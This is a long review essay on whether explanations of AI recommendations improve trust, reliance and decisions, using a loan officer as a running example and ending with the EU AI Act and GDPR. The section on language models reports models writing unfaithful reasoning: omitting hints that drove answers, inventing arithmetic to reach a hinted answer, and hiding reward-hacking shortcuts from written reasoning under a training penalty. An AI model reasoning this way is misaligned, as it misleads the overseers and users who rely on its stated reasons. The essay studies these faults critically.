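Researchers often treat more trust, better-calibrated reliance and better decisions as one result, although an explanation can produce any of them without the others. Suppose the loan officer and the scoring system disagree about 30 applications. The table shows how many of the 30 the officer gets right by switching to the system's answer on 40% or 60% of them, without telling good advice from bad:

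| | Switches on 40% | Switches on 60% |
|---|---|---|
| System is right about 20 of the 30 | 14 right | 16 right |
| System is right about 10 of the 30 | 16 right | 14 right |

An explanation that only made the officer more likely to follow the AI would improve decisions when the AI is right and worsen them when it is wrong. A merely persuasive explanation can therefore look useful in an experiment where the AI is usually right.

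This seems to have happened in some early studies. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), by Bansal and a different group of colleagues, lists eight experiments in which people made decisions with an AI and its explanations. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

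### What raises trust

Fairly good evidence links explanations to higher trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a statistically significant but moderate positive correlation. This supports a weak form of the theory of mental models, in which explanation is one of several influences on trust. The correlation doesn't show that the extra trust was warranted. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, cite an experiment by Malin Eiband and colleagues in which "placebic" explanations, which contained no useful information, produced about as much trust as real ones.

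Dorsch and Moll base much of their case for counterfactuals on *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2022). The experiment involved 180 online workers and two models, one predicting incomes and the other predicting which employees would resign. Workers compared three people and chose the one whose outcome the model would predict most confidently. A control group saw only the facts about each person and the model's prediction. The others also saw a table or graph of how the model's confidence would change if one fact were different.

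These counterfactuals described changes that would alter the model's confidence but not its prediction. For the refused loan, one might read "the model is 57% confident in refusing, but would be 69% confident if the applicant owed $42,000". Workers who saw them were better at judging where the model would be most confident, and rated it more trustworthy.

Dorsch and Moll report that the counterfactuals also improved accuracy and led people to switch to the model's answer more often. But Le and colleagues did not measure switching, and the only accuracy they measured was how well people predicted the model's confidence. Participants never estimated an income themselves and then decided whether to defer to the model. The control group saw neither counterfactuals nor confidence figures, so the figures may have helped more than the counterfactuals did. Graphs did better than tables only on trust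 and satisfaction, and only in the income task.

*Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023) reports similar gains in understanding and trust with the same kinds of data, but some participants wrongly assumed that confidence rose or fell in a straight line as a fact changed. The same assumption would mislead the loan officer. As the applicant's debt falls from $32,000, the model's confidence in its recommendation drops from 57% to 50%, then rises again once the recommendation becomes an approval.

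People's trust does sometimes follow a system's quality. In Ghai and colleagues' *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020), 36 online workers helped train models that predicted whether customers earned more than $80,000. One group labelled customers without seeing a prediction, another judged the model's predictions, and a third judged predictions that came with feature graphs. Every worker worked with both an early model, with about 64% accuracy, and a mature one, with about 80%.

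Workers who saw feature graphs trusted the mature model more than the early one, giving them average ratings of 2.99 and 2.42 out of 5. Showing predictions alone didn't have this effect. Hoffman and colleagues hoped explanations would work this way, but each group had only 12 people. The workers were also rating a whole model, which would help a bank choose between two suppliers but wouldn't help an officer decide a single application.

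### Confidence and its limits

The best evidence on reliance on individual recommendations concerns model confidence. Zhang and colleagues had 72 online workers predict incomes, then let them switch to a model's prediction. Workers who couldn't see the model's confidence switched at about the same rate however confident it was. Those who could see it switched more often when it was above 80%, so their reliance was better calibrated. This was true even when workers had to decide whether to use the model's prediction without seeing it first.

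In a follow-up, nine more workers saw SHAP feature graphs, but they relied on the model no more selectively than people who saw only its prediction. This favours Dorsch and Moll's view, though the direct comparison involved only three groups of nine people.

Showing the model's confidence or feature graphs did not make the final predictions significantly more accurate. Zhang and colleagues point out that the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. The workers were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate than the workers at every level of confidence. When workers distrusted the model's low-confidence predictions, they fell back on their own judgment, which was less accurate.

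A more general reason for the result is that when a model's probabilities are accurate, its confidence in a yes-or-no prediction is never below 50%. If it were, the model would have predicted the opposite. The loan model is 57% confident in refusing, so approving would be right only 43% of the time. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an officer who has no information beyond the model's should therefore accept the refusal. Low confidence is a good reason to look for more information, but the officer shouldn't reverse the recommendation without finding any.

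Zhang and colleagues told half of the 72 workers that the model ignored marital status, and marked it in the display as extra information for them. This didn't change trust or final accuracy much. But in testing, the model was right 83% of the time without marital status and 84% with it, so the extra fact added very little. An officer who knows that the applicant is about to inherit a house has a much bigger advantage.

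Showing people an AI's confidence can also make them too compliant. Ma and colleagues tested 289 American online workers with degrees on the same income task, using an AI that was right 70% of the time. Workers without the AI were right in 72.1% of cases, and those who saw its recommendation and confidence were right in 72.0%. The second group agreed with the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

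The researchers thought people need to know their own chance of being right as well as the machine's. They had each worker judge 20 cases alone and fitted a simple set of decision rules to the answers. The worker corrected the rules, and the software applied them to similar past cases with known outcomes. If the rules did badly on, say, self-employed people in their fifties, the software estimated that the worker would do badly on the next such person.

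Ma and colleagues used these estimates in three ways:

| Design | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Show both estimates, the person's and the AI's | 75.8% |
| Ask for the person's answer first when the person is likelier to be right | 76.7% |
| Explain the prediction, but hide it when the person is likelier to be right | 75.4% |

All three groups did better than either people or the AI alone, mainly because they followed wrong advice less often. Only the second design clearly improved accuracy over showing confidence; the other two differences were marginal. Although decisions improved, the workers didn't report significantly more trust in any of the designs.

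Dorsch and Moll go too far in reading this study as showing that people over-rely on confidence only when it appears without reasons. The first design added an estimate of the worker's own accuracy, not a reason for the AI's prediction, and people in all three groups still accepted some wrong advice. The results fit the case for tested performance at least as well, provided someone also tests the person. A bank could estimate where each officer tends to go wrong, though Ma and colleagues warn that overestimating the accuracy of a professional such as a doctor could make them overconfident.

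### Feature graphs and written reasons

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested whether an explanation adds anything when people can already see the system's confidence. The task was modelled on fraud detection, in which an expert decides whether a computer's alert is genuine, but the participants were students.

In the main test, 102 undergraduates saw ten people whom a model had classed as high earners. They judged whether the model was right, using its confidence and the facts about each person, then saw a SHAP graph and judged again. Accuracy was 59% before the graph and 61% after it, which was not a significant difference. Weerts and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, because a study can miss a real difference if it is too small. The test showed that any real difference was probably smaller than five percentage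 points.

Every participant saw the confidence figures, so the study can't show whether they work better than a graph, only that adding a graph to them helped little. The students still used the graphs, taking a sensible-looking one as support for the prediction and mentally lowering the model's confidence when one looked odd. In a second experiment, with 57 people predicting school results, the graphs drew attention to facts people otherwise ignored. For one pupil, 11 of 29 participants with a graph mentioned absences, compared with 2 of 20 without one. Accuracy again did not improve significantly.

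Whether explanations help people may depend on how much they know about the subject. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, workers who had done well in practice rounds labelled customers more accurately when they had feature graphs. Workers who had done badly were less accurate with the graphs and more likely to accept the model's wrong predictions.

None of the groups in this experiment saw confidence figures, and it was the feature graphs that caused the problem. Dorsch and Moll nevertheless cite it as evidence that displaying confidence can bias people with little knowledge of the subject. They add that deployers usually know their field, so designers needn't worry much about this bias. If deployers do know their field, the same result suggests that feature graphs might help them, which would count against Dorsch and Moll's view that such graphs belong with developers. However, the "knowledgeable"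 workers were hardly experts, since they had practised on only 20 cases.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* reports the strongest of these experiments because it used three tasks, about 100 online workers in each group, and AIs roughly as accurate as the workers. The workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. In every task, workers who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either workers or the AI alone. For beer reviews, average accuracy was 82% for workers alone, 84% for the AI alone, and 89% for the two together.

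Adding explanations didn't improve on this. In the beer task, highlighting the words that most influenced the AI left accuracy at 88%. In both the beer and law school tasks, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the AI made mistakes there that most people could easily see.

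The law school task comes close to testing Dorsch and Moll's proposal. No program could write reasonable explanations for its questions, so the researchers adapted explanations from a preparation book or wrote their own. Each was a short argument in plain English for the AI's answer, much like one a knowledgeable partner might give, and appeared with the AI's confidence. People who read these arguments did no better overall than those who saw only the AI's confidence. The explanations did not include counterfactuals, so the full proposal remains untested.

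The researchers also tried giving people arguments for the AI's two most likely answers whenever its confidence was low. This made people less likely to agree with the AI in these cases, but not significantly more accurate. People who doubt a recommendation still need to find the right answer.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a small study, found a similar gap between people's confidence and their accuracy. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and then saw an explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation, although the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. Their confidence rose over the course of the task. Much of the problem was disuse, since people who were more confident beforehand were less likely to adopt an AI answer that conflicted with their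 own. Getting people to accept more of the AI's answers would have helped, but the explanations didn't do that.

### Similar cases with known outcomes

Explanations based on examples have done better in at least one study. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) asked 26 people to judge either people's incomes or the professions of people described in online biographies. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then the same cases with an AI that was wrong about six of them. For half the cases, they saw LIME's weights as a bar chart or as highlighted words, and for the other half, they saw the two most similar cases in the AI's training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

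Combining the two tasks, participants decided correctly in these shares of cases:

| | LIME weights | Two similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 73% alone, 88% with AI | 68% alone, 88% with AI |
| AI wrong | 40% alone, 21% with AI | 49% alone, 44% with AI |

When the AI was right, people were equally accurate with both kinds of explanation. When it was wrong, their accuracy dropped sharply with LIME's weights, while similar cases did little harm. Overall accuracy was 71% with similar cases, compared with 62.5% for the AI alone.

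Participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest why. The highlighted words drew people's attention away from the rest of a biography, and one participant complained that they made them "think less". With similar cases, people could form their own view first and then compare. One person rejected the AI's answer of "teacher" after noticing that the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, as did the similar biographies of two professors.

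Dorsch and Moll liken these examples to prototypes, and attribute their success to the way people ordinarily reason from cases. But the examples also showed whether the AI had been right, which Dorsch and Moll's prototype explanations do not. When the AI was wrong about the current case, participants decided correctly 20 times out of 23 if it had also been wrong about both similar cases, but only 9 times out of 33 if it had been right about both. People were using the examples as a small sample of the AI's errors, so the result supports the error-boundary version of the theory of mental models at least as much as it supports quasi-partnerships.

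Chen and colleagues call their figures exploratory, and 26 people is a small group. A bank would also struggle to build such a display. It could show an officer similar approved loans that later defaulted, but to question a refusal, the officer would need to see what happened to similar applicants who were refused, and the bank rarely knows that.

### When an explanation makes advice easier to check

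*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) offers a reason why so many explanations fail. People weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they would gain from checking it. In many experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, if someone is guessing the calories in a photographed meal, an AI that lists the calories in each ingredient is little help, because judging the list is as hard as judging the meal.

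They tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Mazes are a good test because finding a route can take a long time, while checking a proposed route for walls can be quick. In easy mazes, explanations did not reduce overreliance, matching the usual finding. In harder mazes they did, because checking the explanation saved people a lot of work. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance further, and so did higher pay for correct answers.

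For the loan officer, the trade-off can be written as:

value of checking = chance of error × share of errors the check catches × loss avoided − cost of checking

Suppose a wrong recommendation costs the bank $600 on average and a check catches half of the errors. If the officer knows only that the system is right 80% of the time, a check is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × $600, or $60, before counting the officer's time. For the refusal with 57% confidence, the chance of error is 43% and the check is worth $129. Confidence shows the officer where checking is most worthwhile, and a good explanation makes the check quicker or more likely to find an error, which is an argument for giving people both.

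A loan officer can't check most explanations of a loan decision the way someone can check a route through a maze. The officer can check whether the applicant owes $32,000 and whether the system left out something important. But the officer can't verify from a bar chart that this applicant will default, or that a debt of $32,000 deserves a weight of −1.1, because that would take data on thousands of loans.

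A counterfactual can show the officer what to look for in that check. The system would have approved the loan if the debt had been $24,000, so the refusal no longer stands if the officer finds that an $8,000 car loan in the records has already been paid off. A list of the facts the system ignores can also guide the check. Both support the modest version of the theory of mental models. They also fit Dorsch and Moll's proposal, provided the officer verifies the reason rather than accepting it as testimony.

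People may dislike designs that make them check an AI's advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study of "cognitive forcing", which made people think before they accepted the advice, for example by showing it after a delay. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but people performed best with the designs they least preferred and least trusted.

### Pooled results and professional users

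*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Whether the AI explained itself or displayed its confidence made no significant difference. Combinations tended to beat the better of the two when people were better than the AI at the task, and to fall short when the AI was better. They also fell short on decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise.

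This is the broadest evidence against the idea that explanations generally improve decisions, and it doesn't support confidence displays either. It supports the case for testing performance, specifically that of the person and the machine together. But an average can hide explanations that help in some settings and harm in others, and Vasconcelos's maze experiments suggest that this is likely. The explanations in the pooled experiments also weren't sorted by how easily people could check them.

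Very few of the participants in these studies resembled the deployers the dispute is about. Le, Ghai, Zhang, Ma and Bansal all used online workers, whose main stake was a small bonus. In Zhang's experiment, workers earned 5 cents for a correct prediction and lost 2 for a wrong one. The students in Weerts and colleagues' study and most of the participants in Chen and colleagues' knew some machine learning but had no professional experience of the task. The loan officer has that experience but doesn't know machine learning.

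Professionals could do better than the participants who stood in for them, because they know things that a model doesn't and can check its advice with less effort. One of Chen's participants overruled the AI about a truck driver's income because they happened to know how well some drivers are paid, and a professional would know such things about many more cases. Chen and colleagues also cite research by Cheng and Chouldechova on child welfare, in which less experienced caseworkers followed a risk score more closely and senior ones investigated further themselves. But professionals may also be busier and more attached to their first impressions, and they seldom get the immediate feedback that workers had in Bansal's and Zhang's experiments.

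A bank could run a more relevant test on its own staff, using old loans whose outcomes it knows. Some officers would see the system's recommendation and confidence level, and others would also see the facts behind the recommendation and their sources. The bank would need to include enough cases where the system was wrong, and count both the good recommendations that officers rejected and the bad ones they accepted.

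## Must an explanation match what the system computed?

A loan officer who reads "refused because the applicant owes $32,000" can check the debt in the bank's records, but not whether it contributed to the refusal. A faithful explanation matches the process that produced the output, but it can have the same wording as one that is merely plausible. A designer who gives users reasons they understand instead of describing the mechanism therefore needs some other way to make sure those reasons match what the system computed.

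### Right output, wrong reason

Many explanation methods, including LIME, build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, use "fidelity" for how closely a surrogate's outputs agree with the original's. (The fidelity condition that Peleška and Krutský propose is stricter, because it concerns how the model reached its output.)

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a surrogate can agree with a model in every case and still use a different feature. In their proof, two features always have the same value, so the model can use one and the surrogate the other without ever disagreeing. Real features rarely match perfectly, but they often overlap. Suppose a bank adopts a new model that ignores debt and refuses everybody from the east of the city, where most applicants happen to owe a lot. A surrogate that refuses anyone with a debt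 above $30,000 would do very well on these 100 past applicants:

| Applicants | Original model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 48 from the east with large debts | Refuse | Refuse |
| 49 from the west with small debts | Approve | Approve |
| 2 from the east with small debts | Refuse | Approve |
| 1 from the west with a large debt | Approve | Refuse |

The surrogate's fidelity is 97%. For an eastern applicant who owes $32,000, it gives the same output as the model but for the wrong reason. An officer who believed that reason might advise the applicant to pay off the debt, which would make no difference.

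The bank could discover this by changing one fact at a time and rerunning the original model. Cutting the debt to zero would leave the refusal in place, while changing the address would reverse it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose a similar test for reasoning in words. They consider a claim irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged.

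This test can also reject true reasons. If a model refuses anyone who has a large debt or a recent default, an applicant with both would still be refused if only one of these facts changed. The test would therefore reject both facts as reasons, although each was enough to justify the refusal under the model's rule.

Barez and colleagues also require the reasoning in a faithful explanation to be correct. An accurate account of the model that refuses the east of the city would fail this requirement because the rule is bad, but the officer needs that account. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses an older definition by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, which requires only that an explanation align with the model's true reasoning process. That definition works better here because it allows for faithful explanations of bad systems.

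### Empty and misleading explanations

People sometimes respond to the form of a reason more than its content. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explained nothing.

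Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea with a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, and another saw placebo explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." A third learned that the app calculated calorie needs and nutritional values, and saw how certain it was.

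| | No explanation | Placebo | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The groups were so small that Eiband and colleagues could only describe the results. The placebo text also promised that the recommended meal would give the best result, which may have persuaded some people to choose the salad. The app was a mock-up with no algorithm behind it, so even the informative explanations described a computation that never happened. The experiment suggests that empty explanations can raise trust, but it can't show whether people respond to how faithful an explanation is. Eiband and colleagues recommend that other researchers include a placebo group, because a rise in trust may have nothing to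 do with what an explanation contains.

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested explanations that were informative but misleading. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students' top choices were prior jail time and prior failures to appear in court, and they objected most to race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the students' top choices. Each of 41 students saw either the model's actual rules or one of three surrogates and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

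| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and the wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with the wanted facts only | 98.2% | 88% |

Everyone judged the same model, so the high trust in the last two rows was unwarranted. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Each group had only about ten people, and they were law students rather than judges, but the differences are very large.

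The result is also some of the best evidence for explaining how a system works. Students who saw the actual rules rejected a bad model, which is what Hoffman and colleagues hoped good explanations would achieve. Testing performance alone would not have exposed the problem, because the model was right in 83% of cases.

Other studies have found people harder to fool. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations didn't raise trust in any condition, and people distrusted a very inaccurate classifier whatever explanation came with it. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none.

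In both of these studies, people could compare the AI's outputs with their own judgement of a text or song. The law students could rely only on the explanation. A loan officer is somewhere in between, with some knowledge of lending but no quick way to check whether a recommendation was right.

Implausible explanations can also reduce trust in accurate systems. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. If an accurate system works in a way that seems strange to users, a faithful explanation could therefore lead them not to use it, so designers have a reason to prefer plausible explanations even when they have nothing to hide.

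### What language models write about their own answers

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) calls the reasons that language models give for their own answers "exoplanations" and argues that presenting them to people who expect an explanation is deceptive design.

Many models also write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. It looks like a record of the computation, and some researchers treat it as one. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that about a quarter presented the chain of thought as a way to interpret the model. Of the 42 papers on medicine, 16 did so.

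Barez and colleagues argue that this is a mistake. One of their examples is the sum 36 + 59. Researchers who traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the model partly relied on looking up the approximate sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

Researchers can also test written reasoning without looking inside the model. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic ran such tests in 2025. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one case, the hint gave the answer to a trigonometry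 problem as 4, and the model invented arithmetic to reach it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2025) also reports systematic omissions, based on more than 9,000 tests.

Some later models acknowledge hints much more often. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, and the rate depended more on how developers had trained the model than on its size. The exact figures are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart.

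Young also searched for keywords that acknowledged the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. This matters for a loan officer, who would probably read only the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava object that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any account in ordinary language has to compress a computation spread across a whole network. When they replaced the entire text of such chains of thought with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, so the written reasoning had contributed to those answers.

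They also asked three fairly small models the same questions many times. With the professor hint, one model had about a 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts, though the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata, extra attempts made little difference.

These results show that omission and falsehood are different faults, but they aren't very reassuring for users, who normally read only one explanation. A model that mentions a hint in one response out of eight has an 88% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts (1 − (7/8)^16), but a user who reads one response has only a one-in-eight chance of seeing it. If the omitted fact decided the outcome, the officer misunderstands the decision whether the explanation is called unfaithful or incomplete.

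Training can make the problem worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts affected the model's written reasoning. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

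If those signs reflect the true number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run without access to the written reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Training a company's loan system to write reasons that officers find trustworthy might have a similar effect, because the training would reward how the reasons sound and not whether they are true.

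Developers can also train models to be more open. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to acknowledge the influence of hints, then, in a second stage, rewarded it for following them. The model acknowledged their influence 8% of the time at first, 42% after the first stage and 94% after the second. After both stages, 6% of its responses contained an undetected shortcut, compared with 88% for a model that had skipped the first stage. Zaman and Srivastava warn, however, that training models to mention hints isn't the same as training them to report what drove their decisions.

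Readers can't make up for these faults by judging the text themselves. Longer explanations made participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study more confident, but according to Young, unfaithful reasoning was longer than faithful reasoning in Anthropic's tests, so length is not a sign of faithfulness. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that explanations can also make false claims more persuasive than true ones.

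### Checking the system or checking the reason

One response to this evidence is that somebody must have a faithful account of the system, even if only experts can read it, and must check the lay version against it. Barez and colleagues recommend methods that change a model's inputs or internal activity and observe what happens to its answers. As a simpler start, a bank's data scientists could take 200 refusals that the officers' screens attributed to debt, lower the debt in each and run the model again. If only six recommendations changed, the bank would have good reason to doubt the explanations. The officers would need to know that the explanations had passed the test, but they wouldn't need to understand how it worked.

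This approach depends on the experts, and the data scientists Kaur and colleagues studied often misread the tools they used. It is also easier to show that a particular reason is false than to show that nothing important is missing. Mechanistic interpretability may help with the second task, but researchers would still have to decide how much of a network's computation to leave out.

Another response is that people can judge a reason on its merits if they can verify it, whatever the system computed. The school method of addition proves that 36 + 59 is 95, even though Claude found the answer differently. Someone checking a route through a maze doesn't need to know how the computer found it. Suppose a loan system recommends refusal and gives the reason that the employer named on the application closed last year. If the officer confirms this by phone, it is a good reason to stop the loan, even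 if the model relied on something else.

But most reasons in lending don't prove their conclusions. An officer who has confirmed that an applicant has a debt still relies on the system to weigh it, and the system hasn't done so if the debt played no part in its calculation.

Checking reasons one at a time can also miss unfair treatment. The model that refuses applicants from the east of the city turned away 48 people with large debts. An officer who checked each of these refusals would find a true and relevant reason every time. The problem appears only when someone compares these applicants with the western applicant who got a loan despite a large debt, or notices that the model also refused two eastern applicants who owed little.

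An explanation's faithfulness to what the system computed matters less when users can verify the conclusion themselves, because they do not have to rely on the system. It matters a great deal when they have to trust the system's conclusion, as loan officers usually do, when they use the explanation to predict what the system will do next, or when they want to know whether the system treats people fairly.

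A bank that can't test which facts affected its system's score could still show loan officers the facts an experienced lender would look into. A debt of $32,000 deserves attention whether or not it affected the score. But the screen should list the debt as something to check, without the word "because".

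## What the law requires people to be told

A bank that can't test which facts affected a score can choose not to show its loan officers reasons for it, but American lenders must give refused applicants the actual reasons if they ask. European law entitles people to an explanation of some automated decisions. These laws mostly require an account that the recipient can use, and what is usable differs for deployers, people affected by the decision and regulators.

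### Deployers and the people who oversee a system

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk, including judging whether people are creditworthy. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a deployer as any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the loan example, the legal deployer is therefore the bank, not the loan officer.

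Article 13 of the Act, in the adopted text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". It also requires instructions that cover a system's capabilities and limitations. Dorsch and Moll object that the Act leaves open what "sufficiently transparent" means, but they misquote the article. They quote it as requiring systems to be "sufficiently transparent to deployers", followed by a sentence about helping deployers understand a system's capabilities and limitations. That second sentence isn't in the article. The first partly resembles an earlier draft, which Algolia's *Article 13* reproduces, but that draft already included the words about interpreting and using the output.

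Those words give transparency a purpose. A system is transparent enough if the bank can interpret its recommendations and use them appropriately, even if nobody there has seen the formula. The real Article 13 is therefore closer to Dorsch and Moll's own view than the version they quoted is. They are still right that the standard is vague. The Act's list of definitions doesn't include "transparent", "explain" or "interpret", and a supplier who used NIST's meaning of "interpret" would write different instructions from one who used Dorsch and Moll's.

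Article 13 requires the instructions to give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups. The loan system's supplier might have to disclose that the system is right on only 60% of self-employed applicants. Shen would put this sort of evidence in a behavior certificate, and it would help an officer learn the system's error boundary. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the article doesn't clearly require a system to explain individual recommendations.

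Article 14 concerns the people who oversee a system, such as the loan officer. The supplier must enable them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it (European Commission, *Article 14*). They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine automatically or too much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes this as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. Automation bias leads to what Lee and See call misuse. Article 14 has no matching clause about disuse, although an officer who keeps overruling good recommendations is presumably not using them "appropriately" under Article 13.

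Neither article mentions trust. Recital 72 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives other reasons for transparency, which are to address concerns about opaque and complex systems and to help deployers meet their own legal obligations.

### What applies in December 2026

Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of EU product safety law.

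| Duty under the AI Act | Recipient | Position for a bank in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support AI literacy (Article 4) | Staff | Applies, in a weakened form |
| Disclose that a chatbot is an AI system (Article 50) | People who use it | Applies |
| Make high-risk systems transparent (Article 13) | Deployers | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Enable human oversight (Article 14) | Overseers | Postponed to December 2027 |
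| Explain individual decisions (Article 86) | Affected people | Applies on paper, with doubtful effect |

The duty about chatbots took effect on 2 August 2026 and applies whatever a system's level of risk, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. It requires that people be told they are dealing with a machine, but not how the machine works. The literacy duty used to require organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since the Omnibus, organisations only have to take measures to support that understanding, and needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

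Older systems get a further exemption. The Act's high-risk rules will cover a lending system put on the market before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using a system it bought in 2026 without ever receiving the instructions described in Article 13. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

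### What a refused applicant can ask for in Europe

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer (European Commission, *Article 86*). It covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer has to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. For the refused loan, the bank might write that a scoring system recommended refusal, that an officer reviewed the case and that the main concern was the debt. The wording does not require the bank to describe how the system turned the debt into a score.

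The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify a lending system as high-risk, though not Article 86 itself. The exemption for older systems is also worded to cover the whole Act, not just the postponed parts. An applicant refused in December 2026 would probably struggle to use Article 86 and do better under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. This may limit its practical impact, according to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society. Article 86 could matter more where a loan officer makes the final decision, since the GDPR right is about automated decisions.

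The leading case on the GDPR right began with a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so she had reason to suspect a mistake. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved". When the city of Vienna rejected her request to enforce that ruling, she went back to court, and the judges asked the CJEU what the company had to disclose.

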